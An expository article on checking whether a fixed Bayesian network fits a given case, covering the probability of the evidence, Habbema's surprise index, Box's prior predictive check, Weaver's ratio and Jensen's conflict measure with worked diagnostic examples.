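# Detecting when a fixed Bayesian network no longer fits its inputs

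## What a fixed Bayesian network assumes about its inputs

A Bayesian network is a probability model represented as a graph. Each node stands for a variable, such as a disease, a symptom or an instrument reading, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly influences the second. People use these networks to reason from uncertain and incomplete information. *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2025) mentions applications including medical diagnosis, forensic science, fault diagnosis, accident investigation and energy systems. Experts may build a network by hand, or a program may learn it from data, and people often combine the two methods.

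A Bayesian network is fixed when its graph and probabilities do not change while it is in use. A fixed network answers any query that its variables can express, including queries about patients or machines that its builders did not anticipate, and these answers have the same form as any others. Since the 1970s, statisticians and builders of expert systems (programs that give reasoned guidance on a narrow problem) have proposed ways to detect such cases. Many of their proposals start from a quantity that the network already computes but most users never look at.

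### From findings to probabilities

The graph has to be directed and acyclic: every link has a direction, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which holds the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values; for a variable without parents the table is just a list of prior probabilities. To get the probability of one complete assignment of values, multiply one entry from each table:

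P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This product is valid because of the missing arrows, which mean that a variable, given the values of its parents, is independent of every other variable that is not downstream of it. This independence greatly reduces how many numbers must be specified. In *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) describe CHILD, a network they developed with the Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London for diagnosing newborn "blue" babies. CHILD has 20 variables and more than a billion possible configurations, but the expert had to supply only 230 independent numbers.

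A user enters evidence, which is a set of findings, each the observed value of one variable. The variables without findings are hidden. The usual query asks for a posterior probability, the probability of some value d of a hidden variable given the evidence e:

P(d | e) = P(d, e) / P(e)

The numerator is the sum of the product formula over all configurations that agree with both d and e. The denominator is the sum of those numerators over every possible d. Practical algorithms arrange the sums to avoid going through the billion configurations one at a time.

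PAIVS (pulmonary atresia with intact ventricular septum) is a malformation with a prior probability of 22%, and one of the six diseases in the CHILD network. The expert judged that 90% of babies with PAIVS have a thickened left heart chamber, and that the referring doctor reports the thickening in 90% of babies who have it and 5% of those who do not. The probability of a positive report for a baby with PAIVS is therefore 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.815. A positive report raises the network's probability of PAIVS to 64%. By Bayes' rule, the overall probability of a positive report is therefore 0.22 × 0.815 / 0.64, or about 0.28.

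### What the division hides

P(e) is the probability that the network assigned in advance to the exact evidence observed. Computing it takes no extra work in the junction tree algorithm, a standard exact method that passes messages between clusters of variables. The constant that normalises the algorithm's final table equals P(e), as Lindskou, Tvedebrink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unity Smoothing for Handling Inconsistent Evidence in Bayesian Networks and Unity Propagation*.

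The probability of the evidence serves only to make the posterior probabilities add up to one. If the evidence were a thousand times less probable under every hypothesis, the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor and the posterior would not change. The posterior depends on how well each hypothesis accounts for the evidence relative to the others, so it can be the same whether the best hypothesis accounts for the evidence well or poorly.

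A small network makes this concrete. A disease D has prior probability 0.1. Four findings are independent of one another given D, and each is present with probability 0.9 if the patient has D and 0.05 if not. This is the oldest and simplest form of diagnostic network, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues give under its traditional name of "idiot's Bayes". A specific pattern with k findings present has the probability

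0.1 × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1⁴⁻ᵏ + 0.9 × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁴⁻ᵏ

in which the first term is the contribution of patients with D and the second that of patients without it.

| Findings present | Probability of one specific pattern | Number of such patterns | Probability of all of them together | Posterior probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7331 | 1 | 0.7331 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.0387 | 4 | 0.1547 | 0.23% |
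| 2 | 0.00284 | 6 | 0.0170 | 28.5% |
| 3 | 0.0074 | 4 | 0.0296 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 0.0656 | 1 | 0.0656 | 99.99% |

Patients with D have 3.6 findings on average, and patients without it have 0.2. Having exactly two findings is unusual in both groups, occurring in 4.9% of patients with D and 1.4% of the others. Each pattern with two findings present is less probable than any pattern in the other rows. When given one of these two-finding patterns, the network returns a 28.5% chance of disease with no warning.

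The 28.5% is calculated correctly, but a user cannot tell from the posterior alone whether the network describes the patient well. Suppose a second network has the same prior and a single finding, present in 72% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. When that finding is present, the posterior is 28.6%, but the probability of the evidence is 0.25, about ninety times that of the two-finding pattern. The second network's patient is ordinary, whereas neither hypothesis describes the patient with the two-finding pattern well.

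Inference fails visibly only when P(e) is exactly zero, which makes the division impossible. *Solutions 4*, an answer sheet from Aalborg University, gives an example using HUGIN, a commercial program for Bayesian networks. When three findings are entered into a network with the variables Cold and Angina, HUGIN returns an error message about inconsistent evidence or numerical underflow. The student then changes the tables very slightly and tries again. P(e) is now about 7.5 in ten million, and the network assigns a probability of 97% to mild angina.

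People make that kind of change for good reasons. When a program estimates a table from counts, any combination missing from the data gets probability zero, and Lindskou and colleagues distinguish these accidental zeros from structural ones, which stand for outcomes that cannot happen. The common remedy, Laplace smoothing, adds a small pseudo-count to every cell. With a pseudo-count of 1, a value of a two-valued variable that never occurred in 56 matching records gets probability 1/58. The structural zeros vanish as well. Lindskou and colleagues' own method is more sparing and replaces a zero only when a case runs into it, and they found its predictions about as accurate as those under Laplace smoothing. For someone who needs a prediction from every record this is sensible. For someone who wants to hear about strange records, either remedy removes the only alarm that came built in. (The four-finding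 network never had one, since none of its entries is zero.)

### The closed world

*Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1990) describes a network as a closed world with a finite set of variables and causal relations that hold only under certain constraints. One example is a diagnostic system that monitors pregnancy from blood analyses and includes only the diseases that matter in pregnant women. If the blood comes from a man, the constraints fail and the model does not cover the case. But the sample has values for all the usual measurements, and the network will divide its probability among conditions of pregnancy, the only ones it contains.

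Laskey (2013), in *Conflict and Surprise*, first published in 1991, states the same idea formally. She borrows the term "small world" for the restricted set of possibilities in a model, and writes q for the proposition that the model's assumptions hold. Every probability in the network is then a probability given q. In the pregnancy monitor, q includes "this blood comes from a pregnant woman". Because q is not a node in the network, no finding can lower its probability, however odd the finding is. The consequences Laskey lists include a medical system that confidently misdiagnoses a patient whose disease is missing from the model, and a threat-assessment system that mistakes false targets created by electronic interference for real ones.

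Often the assumption that every possibility is listed concerns a single variable. The disease node of CHILD has six values, and its builders assumed that exactly one of them applies to each baby. If a baby has a seventh condition, the network still assigns the six values probabilities that add up to 100%. Van der Gaag and Renooij trace the assumption that exactly one value applies to diagnostic programs of the 1960s, whose makers adopted it to keep the computation manageable. If n hypotheses can occur together, a program has to evaluate 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, compared with only n if the hypotheses are mutually exclusive.

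The same problem can affect a variable with the values "D" and "not D", even though every patient either has D or does not, because the network's tables also make assumptions about the patients without D. In the four-finding network, "not D" means a population in which each finding occurs independently in 5% of people. Suppose that 1% of the people without D have another disease, which always produces the first two findings and leaves the other two at their usual 5%. For a patient with just those two findings, the correct probability of D is then 7.4%, but the fixed network still gives 28.5%.

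The team behind MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders, added "other" states and "other" variables to represent unknown causes. Jensen and colleagues report a claim of fair success but describe three difficulties. First, nobody can specify what effects an unknown cause should have, so the MUNIN team entered conflicting data and adjusted the probability tables until "other" became likely where it should. Second, each "other" state responds to evidence only locally, while a conflict may involve findings from across the graph. Third, the additions can greatly enlarge the structure used for inference.

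### Four explanations of an odd case

Improbable evidence can come about in several ways, which call for different responses.

An unlikely input may describe a rare case that the network does cover. About 1.7% of the patients who satisfy every assumption of the four-finding network have exactly two findings, and 28.5% is the figure to use for them. Kim and Valtorta (2013), in *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, think it important for a system to separate such cases from those it is not equipped to handle. They imagine a program for classifying geological resources that receives a sample from the moon. The data will look very unlikely, and a naive user will wonder whether the sample is an unusual one of a known kind or something the program should not be classifying.

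A finding may also be wrong. If a patient with D has all four findings but somebody records two of them as absent, the posterior falls from 99.99% to 28.5%. The patient belongs to the domain and only the record is wrong, so the remedy is to repeat the measurement. A builder can model some of these errors, but not kinds that nobody anticipated. CHILD, for example, has separate variables for the thickened heart chamber and the doctor's report of it.

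A case is out of domain when the patient or sample violates the network's assumptions, as with the man's blood and the lunar rock. The user should then disregard any answer the network gives. The findings in such a case can look ordinary. If a disease missing from the four-finding network produced all four findings, the network would assign them a probability of 0.0656, which is not unusually low, and would diagnose D with near certainty.

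Whether a case counts as rare or as out-of-domain depends on the network as much as on the case. In an example from Jensen and colleagues, Mr Holmes monitors his home burglar alarm and seismometer from his office. Burglars and earthquakes set off the alarm, and both shake the seismometer. One afternoon the alarm goes off while the seismometer shows no vibration. The course slides *Analyses in Bayesian Networks* put the probability of this combination at 0.012, but entering the two findings only updates the probabilities of burglary and earthquake, and the new values don't indicate a problem. Suppose the cause is a flood. Holmes's first network has no variable for floods, so the case lies outside it. If a revised network includes a flood variable with prior probability 0.001, the same case is rare but within its domain.

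The fourth possibility is that the population the cases come from changes permanently. The tables are then wrong for every patient, including those who look entirely normal. Spiegelhalter and colleagues met a version of this problem when building CHILD. Distant paediatricians decided which babies to refer to Great Ormond Street, so the frequencies at the hospital depended partly on those doctors' habits, and a network with fixed tables would not adjust if the habits changed. The team altered the links around the baby's age to allow for this selection, and thought that ideally the network should describe unselected babies and include another node for the decision to refer.

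If the prevalence of D rises from 10% to 30% and nothing else changes, the correct posterior for a patient with two findings becomes 61%, but the four-finding network still gives 28.5%. A single patient provides almost no evidence of the change, because its most visible effect is that the share of patients with all four findings rises from 6.6% to 19.7%. Detecting this takes a run of cases, and the remedy is to re-estimate the tables.

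These explanations can be impossible to tell apart from the findings alone. Jensen and colleagues concede that two of them, a case the model does not cover and a case with flawed data, cannot be distinguished using the model. A check can offer a reason to look at the patient, the instrument or the recent records.

### P-values and false alarms

Checks of this kind reduce the evidence to a number, called a statistic, and compare it with the values expected under the network. They usually do this with a p-value, which is the probability, calculated under the network, of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. If the statistic is the number of findings present and large numbers count as extreme, a patient with all four findings has a p-value of 0.0656, and a patient with two has 0.0170 + 0.0296 + 0.0656 = 0.112. Two findings are therefore unremarkable by this statistic, although no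 pattern in the table is less probable. The usefulness of a p-value depends on how "extreme" is defined. A p-value is also calculated on the assumption that the network fits, so a value of 0.01 does not mean a 1% chance that the network covers the case.

A rule's false-alarm rate is how often, across cases, it raises an alarm when the network still fits. A rule that flags every patient with exactly two findings has a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, or about 170 in 10,000 covered patients. If a rule raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 5% or less, its false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The rate can be lower when the statistic takes few values. For example, if the statistic is the number of findings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0656, so the rule would never raise an alarm.

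Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 patients are out-of-domain and, in the best case for the rule, all 10 show exactly two findings. The rule flags all 10, but it also flags about 170 patients whom the network covers, so roughly one alarm in eighteen is real.

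## When the probability of the evidence counts as too low

The simplest test would raise an alarm whenever P(e), the probability of the evidence, falls below a cut-off, say one in a thousand. Laskey describes general agreement among AI researchers that improbable evidence should arouse suspicion, but says the difficulty is defining "low".

In *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013, first published in 1990), Laskey gives the example of a weighted coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. The most likely sequence of ten tosses is all heads, which has a probability of only 0.35. For a hundred tosses, all heads is still the most likely sequence, but its probability is about 0.00003. Every other sequence is even less probable, so anyone who rejected the coin's description over a probability that small would have to reject it whatever the tosses showed.

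Each further finding also lowers P(e) or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the four-finding network had twenty findings instead, each with the same probabilities as before. A patient with D would have 18 of them on average, and one specific pattern of 18 has a probability of 0.00015. That patient is typical of D, yet the evidence is nineteen times less probable than the unusual two-finding pattern in the smaller network. A fixed cut-off also fails within a single network if patients have different numbers of tests, because it tends to flag those who have had the most.

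### Habbema's surprise index

What counts as low therefore has to depend on the other results that the same tests could have given. J. D. F. Habbema, writing about medical diagnosis in 1976, proposed adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of findings that are no more probable than the one observed:

S(e) = sum of P(e′) over every e′ with P(e′) ≤ P(e)

Here e′ runs over all possible combinations of values of the observed variables. The total, called the surprise index, is a p-value in which "extreme" means "improbable", so an alarm threshold on it caps the false-alarm rate, however many findings there are. Jensen and colleagues report that Habbema considered a threshold between 1% and 10% realistic.

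In the four-finding network, the six two-finding patterns are the least probable, so their surprise index is 6 × 0.00284, or 0.0170. For a patient with three findings, the sum also includes the four three-finding patterns, and it keeps growing in the same way for more probable patterns.

| Findings present | Probability of one specific pattern | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7331 | 1.000 |
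| 1 | 0.0387 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.00284 | 0.0170 |
| 3 | 0.0074 | 0.0466 |
| 4 | 0.0656 | 0.267 |

The choice of threshold within Habbema's range matters a lot. At 1% the rule never raises an alarm in this network. At 2% it flags the patients with two findings. At 5% it also flags those with three, to whom the network gives a 98.6% probability of D. The false-alarm rate is then 4.7%, within the guaranteed limit, but the rule flags 34% of the patients with D and 1.4% of the others. Only a tenth of patients have D, so ordinary variation among those patients is improbable in the population as a whole.

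Jensen and colleagues give a surprise index of 3% for the case in which Mr Holmes's alarm is ringing and his seismometer stays still. This case would also trigger a warning at a threshold of 5% but not at 1%. Neither they nor Laskey reports testing the index on real cases.

### Box's check on a whole data set

The statistician George Box asked the same question of an entire data set in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He saw scientific work as an alternation between estimation, which takes a model for granted and works out what the data imply, and criticism, which asks whether the model could plausibly have produced the data at all. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, matches the two activities to two factors of the model's joint probability for the data y and the unknown quantities θ:

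P(y, θ) = P(θ | y) × P(y)

The posterior serves for estimation, and P(y), the probability of the data, serves for criticism. A Bayesian network splits P(d, e) into P(d | e) and P(e) in exactly this way. Box's check, which statisticians call the prior predictive p-value, is the probability under the model of getting a data set no more probable than the observed one. If the data set is a single patient, and the hidden variables take the place of θ, the result is the surprise index. (Box notes that Aitchison and Aitken's "atypicality indices", from the same year as Habbema's proposal, rest on a similar idea.)

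Box's worked example is a series of ten trials with an unknown success rate. The prior has a mean of 0.2 and carries about as much weight as twenty earlier trials. If three trials succeed, Box gives a p-value of 0.42, which is no reason to question the model. (His formula yields 0.49, but the conclusion is the same.) If eight succeed, the p-value is 0.0013, and the posterior mean is 0.4, far from both the prior mean of 0.2 and the observed rate of 0.8.

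Box also considers a prior concentrated so sharply on 0.2 that no data can move it. The check then becomes the ordinary significance test for a success rate of 0.2. Data can't change a fixed network's probability tables either, so a contradiction between the tables and the data can appear only in the probability of the data.

Computing the posterior probability of each of several candidate models still assumes a closed world, because it compares only the models on the list. Box gives an example in which three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the third looks safe. If a fourth model that nobody had thought of were a thousand times more probable given the data than the other three together, including it would have reduced the third model's probability to below 0.1%.

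Bayarri and Berger (2000), who credit Box with popularising the p-value, point out that it tests the prior along with the rest of the model, so a poor prior can make an excellent model look wrong. They add that analysts often want to use a "noninformative" prior, which is typically improper (its total probability is not finite), and the p-value can't be calculated from an improper prior. Concerns like these led many Bayesians to average over the posterior instead, which gives the posterior predictive check. Both concerns are weaker for a fixed network, because its users would want to know if a prior such as disease prevalence were wrong, and its priors always add up to one.

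Like any p-value, Box's depends on the choice of statistic, and he allows the check to use a summary of the data. If the check uses the probability of the exact pattern of findings, a patient with all four findings is less surprising than a patient with one (p-values of 0.27 and 0.20). If it uses the probability of the number of findings, the patient with all four is more surprising (0.11 and 0.27). This sensitivity is a good reason to use the p-value as Box intended, as a rough guide to which oddities are worth pursuing rather than as a formal test.

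### Comparison with the expected probability

In her 1990 paper, Laskey suggested dividing P(e) by its expected value instead. This is the average of P(e) over the cases that the network would generate, and it equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all the combinations. Weaver had defined the inverse of this ratio in 1948, as Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013) recount in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*. He wanted to distinguish surprising events from rare ones. Every outcome of a long series of coin tosses is improbable, but one of them has to happen, so an event is surprising only if it is improbable compared with the alternatives. Weaver also called his ratio a surprise index, but it is not the same quantity as Habbema's sum.

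The expected probability in the four-finding network is 0.548, nearly all of it from the pattern with no findings. Weaver's ratio is 193 for a two-finding pattern, 74 for three findings, 14 for one, 8 for four and 0.75 for none. The two-finding pattern is again the oddest, but the ratio doesn't set a threshold, because it isn't a probability and implies no particular false-alarm rate.

Weaver's ratio doesn't solve the problem of many findings either. If Laskey's coin lands heads exactly 90 times in 100 tosses, in some particular order, the result is highly typical. But the probability of that sequence is about 300,000 times smaller than the expected value, because sequences with nearly all heads contribute most of the expected value. The same sequence has a Habbema index of 0.55. Williamson and colleagues keep Weaver's ratio manageable by applying it to one variable at a time, after entering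 the findings for the others. In their test network, this means comparing only the variable's four possible values.

### Estimating the index by simulation

Sixteen patterns are easy to list, but twenty two-valued findings have about a million patterns and forty have about a trillion. This is why Jensen and colleagues consider the surprise index intractable in general. Laskey considers the expected probability intractable too.

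Simulation can estimate the surprise index without the list. Starting with the variables that have no parents, a program draws a value for each variable from the row of its table that matches the values already drawn for its parents. It then discards the values of the variables that are hidden in the real case, computes P(e′) for what is left, and records whether P(e′) ≤ P(e). The estimate is the proportion of simulated cases in which P(e′) ≤ P(e).

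The program must run inference on every simulated case to compute P(e′), which takes one inward sweep of messages in a junction tree. Drawing the case gives the probability of the full configuration, including the hidden values, but the comparison needs the sum over all hidden values that could have accompanied the same findings. Counting how often each pattern occurs can't replace this computation, because the rare patterns that matter here will mostly appear once or not at all.

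The number of cases required follows from the binomial distribution. If the true index is p and the program simulates N cases, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). With an index of 1% and 1,000 cases, about ten cases fall in the tail and the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the index takes about 10,000 cases. Fewer are enough to check only whether the index is below 1%, because if it were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no tail case in 300 simulations would be under 5%.

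A laboratory that does the same tests on every patient can run the simulation in advance, store the simulated probabilities in order, and look up where each new patient's probability falls among them. If the tests vary from patient to patient, each set of tests needs its own simulation.

### Data that did not occur

The surprise index depends on findings that nobody observed, so it conflicts with the likelihood principle, which Laskey describes as a central tenet of Bayesian theory. Under this principle, data affect an inference only through the probability that each hypothesis assigns to what happened, and results that could have occurred but did not are irrelevant.

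Box himself raises a variation on the ten trials that shows the conflict. Suppose the experimenter had planned to stop at the eighth success, not after ten trials, and happened to reach it on the tenth. The posterior stays the same, but the check changes because the possible outcomes are now numbers of trials, and very long series are among the improbable ones. Box says only that the check would be "somewhat different", and that this is appropriate. Under his formula, the p-value rises from 0.0013 to 0.04, crossing a 1% threshold. Similarly, two doctors may have identical findings for a patient, but the set of possible results differs if one of them would have ordered another test after a different early result.

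Laskey replies in a footnote that the principle applies to an agent's "true" model. A network approximates that model, and the probabilities of unobserved data may be relevant to whether the approximation is still tenable. Box similarly holds that the principle applies to estimation, which temporarily assumes the model is true, but not to criticism, which treats the model as doubtful.

This answers the charge of inconsistency. It does not establish that a low index is good evidence of misfit, and Laskey's own formula suggests why it may not be. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the network's assumptions have failed are

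odds after the evidence = odds before × P(e | assumptions fail) / P(e | assumptions hold)

and no unobserved data appear anywhere in it. The surprise index is a way of managing without the numerator, which nobody has worked out, and sometimes it manages badly. Take again the unlisted disease that affects 1% of the people without D and always produces the first two findings. A patient with exactly those two findings has a 74% chance of having it. A patient with only the first and third findings cannot have it. The surprise index is 0.0170 for both. Laskey's proposal for filling the gap is a straw model, a crude alternative that supplies a rough numerator and serves only to raise suspicion.

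### Rare samples and moon rocks

Low probability alone cannot distinguish Kim and Valtorta's moon sample from an unusual sample of a known kind. Kim and Valtorta warn that trusting the geological program's classification could be disastrous or very expensive. They think the best test would be a comparison with a model of the full world, but concede that nobody can build one.

Laskey offers some help with the rare samples. If evidence is improbable because the hypothesis that explains it well is rare, further findings that the hypothesis predicts should make the case look less odd. Suppose one sample in a thousand is a mineral that shows every feature tested, while each feature occurs independently in 10% of other samples. After three positive tests on a piece of this mineral, the surprise index is 0.2%. After ten, it is 7%, because many of the patterns that ordinary samples produce are then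 less probable than the mineral's.

A moon rock that shows the first three features also has an index of 0.2%, and at that point nothing distinguishes it from the mineral. If it then shows only five of the ten features, its index is still about 0.2%, and the rare mineral no longer explains its features. If it shows all ten, its index rises to 7% as well, and the network identifies it as the mineral with near certainty.

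## Conflict among the findings of one case

The surprise index compares a case with every other result that the same tests could have given, and the number of those results makes it expensive. Jensen and colleagues wanted a warning sign that a program could compute from the observed findings alone. They start from the idea that correct findings from one coherent case should support each other. A disease tends to produce its symptoms together, so seeing one makes the next more likely, and the whole set is more probable than it would be if the findings had nothing to do with one another. Their conflict measure checks whether this holds for the case at hand:

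conf(x, …, y) = log₂ [ P(x) × … × P(y) / P(x, …, y) ]

The numerator is the product of the findings' separate probabilities, each taken before the user enters any evidence. The denominator is the probability of all the findings together, P(e). If the findings are independent in the network, the two are equal and the measure is zero. A negative value means the findings are more probable together than they would be under independence. A positive value means they are less probable together, which Jensen and colleagues treat as a sign of possible conflict. The logarithm has base 2, so a conflict of 3 means the combination is one-eighth as probable as it would be under independence.

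In the four-finding network, a tenth of patients have D. Each finding is present in 90% of them and 5% of the rest, or 13.5% of all patients. For a patient with two specific findings present and two absent, the numerator is 0.135² × 0.865², or 0.0136. The joint probability is 0.00284, so the ratio is 4.8 and the conflict is +2.26. For a patient with all four findings, the numerator is 0.135⁴, or 0.00033, and the joint probability is 0.0656, so the conflict is −7.63.

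| Findings present | Product of separate probabilities | Joint probability | Conflict | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5598 | 0.7331 | −0.39 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.0874 | 0.0387 | +1.18 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.0136 | 0.00284 | +2.26 | 0.0170 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0074 | −1.80 | 0.0466 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.0656 | −7.63 | 0.267 |

Both measures pick out the patient with two findings as the oddest, but they disagree about the patients with one and three. Three findings would trigger a surprise-index warning at the 5% threshold, yet their conflict is negative because 29% of patients with D have exactly three. The conflict measure is the better guide there. A single finding is unremarkable by the surprise index but has a conflict of +1.18. Two-thirds of the patients with any given finding have D, and patients with D nearly always have other findings too, so a patient with only one finding looks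 incoherent. However, the network gives this patient a 99.8% probability of not having D, and 15% of all the patients it covers have exactly one finding.

A patient whose four findings all come from a disease missing from the network also scores −7.63, because the findings do support each other.

### Computing the measure

Besides P(e), which inference already produces, the conflict measure needs only one probability per finding, and the network has those before any evidence arrives.

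Laskey describes how to build up P(e) by entering the findings one at a time. Before entering each finding, the program reads off its current probability, given everything entered so far, and multiplies the running total by it. The conflict accumulates in the same way, with each new finding x adding

log₂ [ P(x) / P(x | earlier findings) ]

For the earlier patient with two findings, the first finding adds nothing because there is not yet another finding for it to conflict with. It raises the probability of the second from 13.5% to 62%, so the second's presence lowers the total to −2.19. Together they make the other two findings more probable as well. The probability that the third is absent drops from 86.5% to 12%, so its absence adds 2.81. The absence of the fourth adds another 1.64, bringing the total to +2.26. Entering the findings in a different order changes the individual contributions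 but not the total.

In a junction tree, the program doesn't have to process findings one at a time. During the inward sweep of messages, clusters combine evidence from different branches. If the tables start out normalised, the entries of a cluster's updated table add up to the joint probability of all the findings that have reached it. The sweep that computes P(e) therefore also gives the probabilities of many smaller groups of findings. Jensen and colleagues built this calculation into HUGIN and report that the extra time and memory were negligible.

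### Splitting a conflict into parts

These intermediate probabilities help to show where a conflict comes from. Suppose that findings x, y and z arrive at a cluster from one branch, and u and v from another. Multiplying the top and bottom of the ratio by P(x, y, z) × P(u, v) and regrouping gives

conf(x, y, z, u, v) = log₂ [ P(x, y, z) × P(u, v) / P(x, y, z, u, v) ] + conf(x, y, z) + conf(u, v)

The first term treats each group as a single finding, so it measures the conflict between the groups. The other two measure the conflicts within them. Jensen and colleagues call the total the global conflict and the first term the local conflict, because the first term arises at the cluster where the groups meet. The same decomposition works for more than two groups and can be repeated inside each group.

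For the patient with two findings, one natural split separates the present findings from the absent ones. The two present findings support each other (−2.19), as do the two absent ones, slightly (−0.12), and the conflict between the groups is +4.57. This fits the intuition that half the evidence points to D and half points away from it. But someone could equally well pair each present finding with an absent one. Each pair then has an internal conflict of +1.17, and almost none remains between the pairs. The total conflict is the same under both groupings, but where it appears depends entirely on the grouping. HUGIN takes its grouping from the junction tree, which is designed for efficient computation and not to represent causes. Jensen and colleagues say they would like the grouping to depend less on the junction tree.

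A total can also be negative while part of the evidence is in serious conflict. Nielsen and Jensen (2005), in *Alert Systems for production Plants*, warn of this in systems whose sensors normally agree closely, such as the power station they studied. Strong agreement within each group of sensors lowers the total and can outweigh a disagreement between groups.

Kim and Valtorta use an invented cancer network in which two findings can conflict. A lump the doctor can feel points to breast cancer, and so usually to a woman. Diabetes points to liver cancer, which is more common among the network's men. The two findings have a joint probability of 0.0452 and separate probabilities of 0.252 and 0.247, so their conflict is +0.46. A positive X-ray, which either cancer can cause, is consistent with both findings. Adding it brings the total conflict to −0.77, so a program that checks only the total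 detects no conflict.

Nielsen and Jensen also give a formula for what a single finding contributes. Removing finding x from the evidence lowers the total by exactly

log₂ [ P(x) / P(x | all the other findings) ]

They use it to trace an alert by repeatedly removing the finding that contributes most until the conflict falls below a threshold. For the patient with two findings present, each absent finding contributes 1.64 and each present one 0.98, so this procedure would first remove one of the absent findings. Checking the absent findings is right if the patient has D and somebody failed to record two of the findings. But if the patient has an unlisted disease that produces only the first two, all four findings are correct, and a doctor following the procedure would repeat a test whose result was correct.

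### The test on MUNIN

Jensen and colleagues tried the measure on small fictitious examples and on a large part of MUNIN, the network for muscle and nerve disorders. This part covered the abductor pollicis brevis, a muscle at the base of the thumb. They asked Steen Andreassen, who had built the model, for a complete set of findings from a normal muscle. They expected these findings to get a low score.

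The set scored 23.3. According to the network, the findings were about ten million times less probable together than they would have been if independent. The split traced the conflict to one cluster of the junction tree, and the evidence coming from two clusters looked inconsistent. When the team went back to Andreassen, he saw that he had given them the wrong value for one amplitude, 200 microvolts instead of 540. They had entered it at one of the two suspect clusters. With the correct amplitude, the total fell to −1.5, and no part of the tree showed a positive conflict.

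Two further trials tested whether the measure distinguishes conflicting findings from illness. Typical findings for a patient with moderate proximal myopathy, a disease of the muscles nearest the trunk, gave large negative values, which indicate no conflict, because the symptoms belong together. The team then entered a healthy patient's findings along with the disease, as if it had been observed. The disease was compatible with a couple of the normal findings taken alone but conflicted with the full set. A doctor could test a possible diagnosis in the same way.

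The wrong amplitude is good evidence that the measure can catch a bad reading, since the error was accidental and the team didn't know about it, but it is only one error in one set of findings. Andreassen supplied both the network and the data, so the two were likely to agree once he had corrected his mistake. The trials don't show how often real patients with disorders MUNIN covers would score above zero, which matters just as much to a user.

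### When a rare cause explains a conflict

A positive value can also come from a rare case that the network covers. For Mr Holmes's ringing alarm and still seismometer, which have a surprise index of 3%, Jensen and colleagues calculate a conflict of 4.5. The rounded probabilities in the slides *Analyses in Bayesian Networks* give almost the same result. The alarm has a probability of 0.55 (Holmes's network gives burglary a prior probability of 0.5), the still seismometer 0.44, and the two together 0.012. The product of the first two is 0.242, twenty times the joint probability, so the conflict is 4.3. (The slides print 3.0 because they use natural logarithms.) The posterior probability of burglary, 38%, does not reveal this conflict.

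To find out whether some hypothesis H could account for the findings, treat H as one more finding and compute the conflict again. Since P(x, …, y, H) equals P(x, …, y) × P(H | x, …, y), the new total is

conf(x, …, y, H) = conf(x, …, y) + log₂ [ P(H) / P(H | x, …, y) ]

The total becomes negative, and H explains the conflict away, when

log₂ [ P(H | x, …, y) / P(H) ] > conf(x, …, y)

In words, the findings must raise the probability of H by a larger factor than the factor by which they conflict. Ordinary inference already produces the posterior probability of every value of every variable, so a program can check this condition for each one without anyone having to think of the right hypothesis first.

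Holmes's revised network includes floods, with a prior probability of 0.001. The conflict between the alarm and the seismometer is still 4.5. For a flood, the left side of the condition is 5.6, so a flood explains the conflict away and leaves a total of −1.1. However, a gain of 5.6 multiplies the prior by only about 49, so the probability of a flood is still roughly 5%. Holmes knows that a flood would account for what he sees, but he has little reason to believe there is one. When he looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, adding this finding raises the network's probability of a flood to 0.84.

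The gap between "would explain" and "probably happened" is built into the condition. Bayes' rule turns it into

P(x, …, y | H) > P(x) × … × P(y)

and the prior probability of H has disappeared. A cause that occurs once in a billion cases passes as easily as one that occurs once in a hundred, provided it makes the findings likely enough. The check is best used to suggest what to look for next, as the rain does here. In the slides' version of the story, which has a flood prior of 0.006, entering the rain as a third finding brings the conflict down from about 4.4 to −0.35, and the flood's probability reaches 0.99. The alarm and the seismometer still conflict when taken as a pair, but the three findings together make sense.

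A hypothesis can explain a conflict only if the network contains it. In the four-finding network, two findings raise the probability of D from 10% to 28.5%, a gain of 1.51, which is too small to explain the conflict of 2.26. The absence of D becomes less probable, so it can't explain the conflict either. For a patient with a single finding, which is very common, the probability that D is absent rises from 90% to 99.8%, a gain of 0.15, which is also too small to explain the conflict of 1.18.

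### Positive values from a correct network

Jensen and colleagues assert, without proof, that the joint probability of the findings from a covered case should normally exceed the product of their individual probabilities. Laskey objects that this can be false more often than not, even when the network is exactly right. Her example has two variables, X and Y, with three values each. The table gives the joint probability of each combination, followed by its conflict.

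| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.1125 (−0.014) | 0.11 (+0.007) | 0.11 (+0.007) |
| x₂ | 0.1125 (−0.014) | 0.11 (+0.007) | 0.11 (+0.007) |
| x₃ | 0.11 (+0.029) | 0.1125 (−0.014) | 0.1125 (−0.014) |

Five of the nine combinations have a positive conflict, and each has a probability of 0.11. If cases follow this table, 55% of them will have a positive conflict. A user who treated every value above zero as a warning would therefore get warnings in most cases, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

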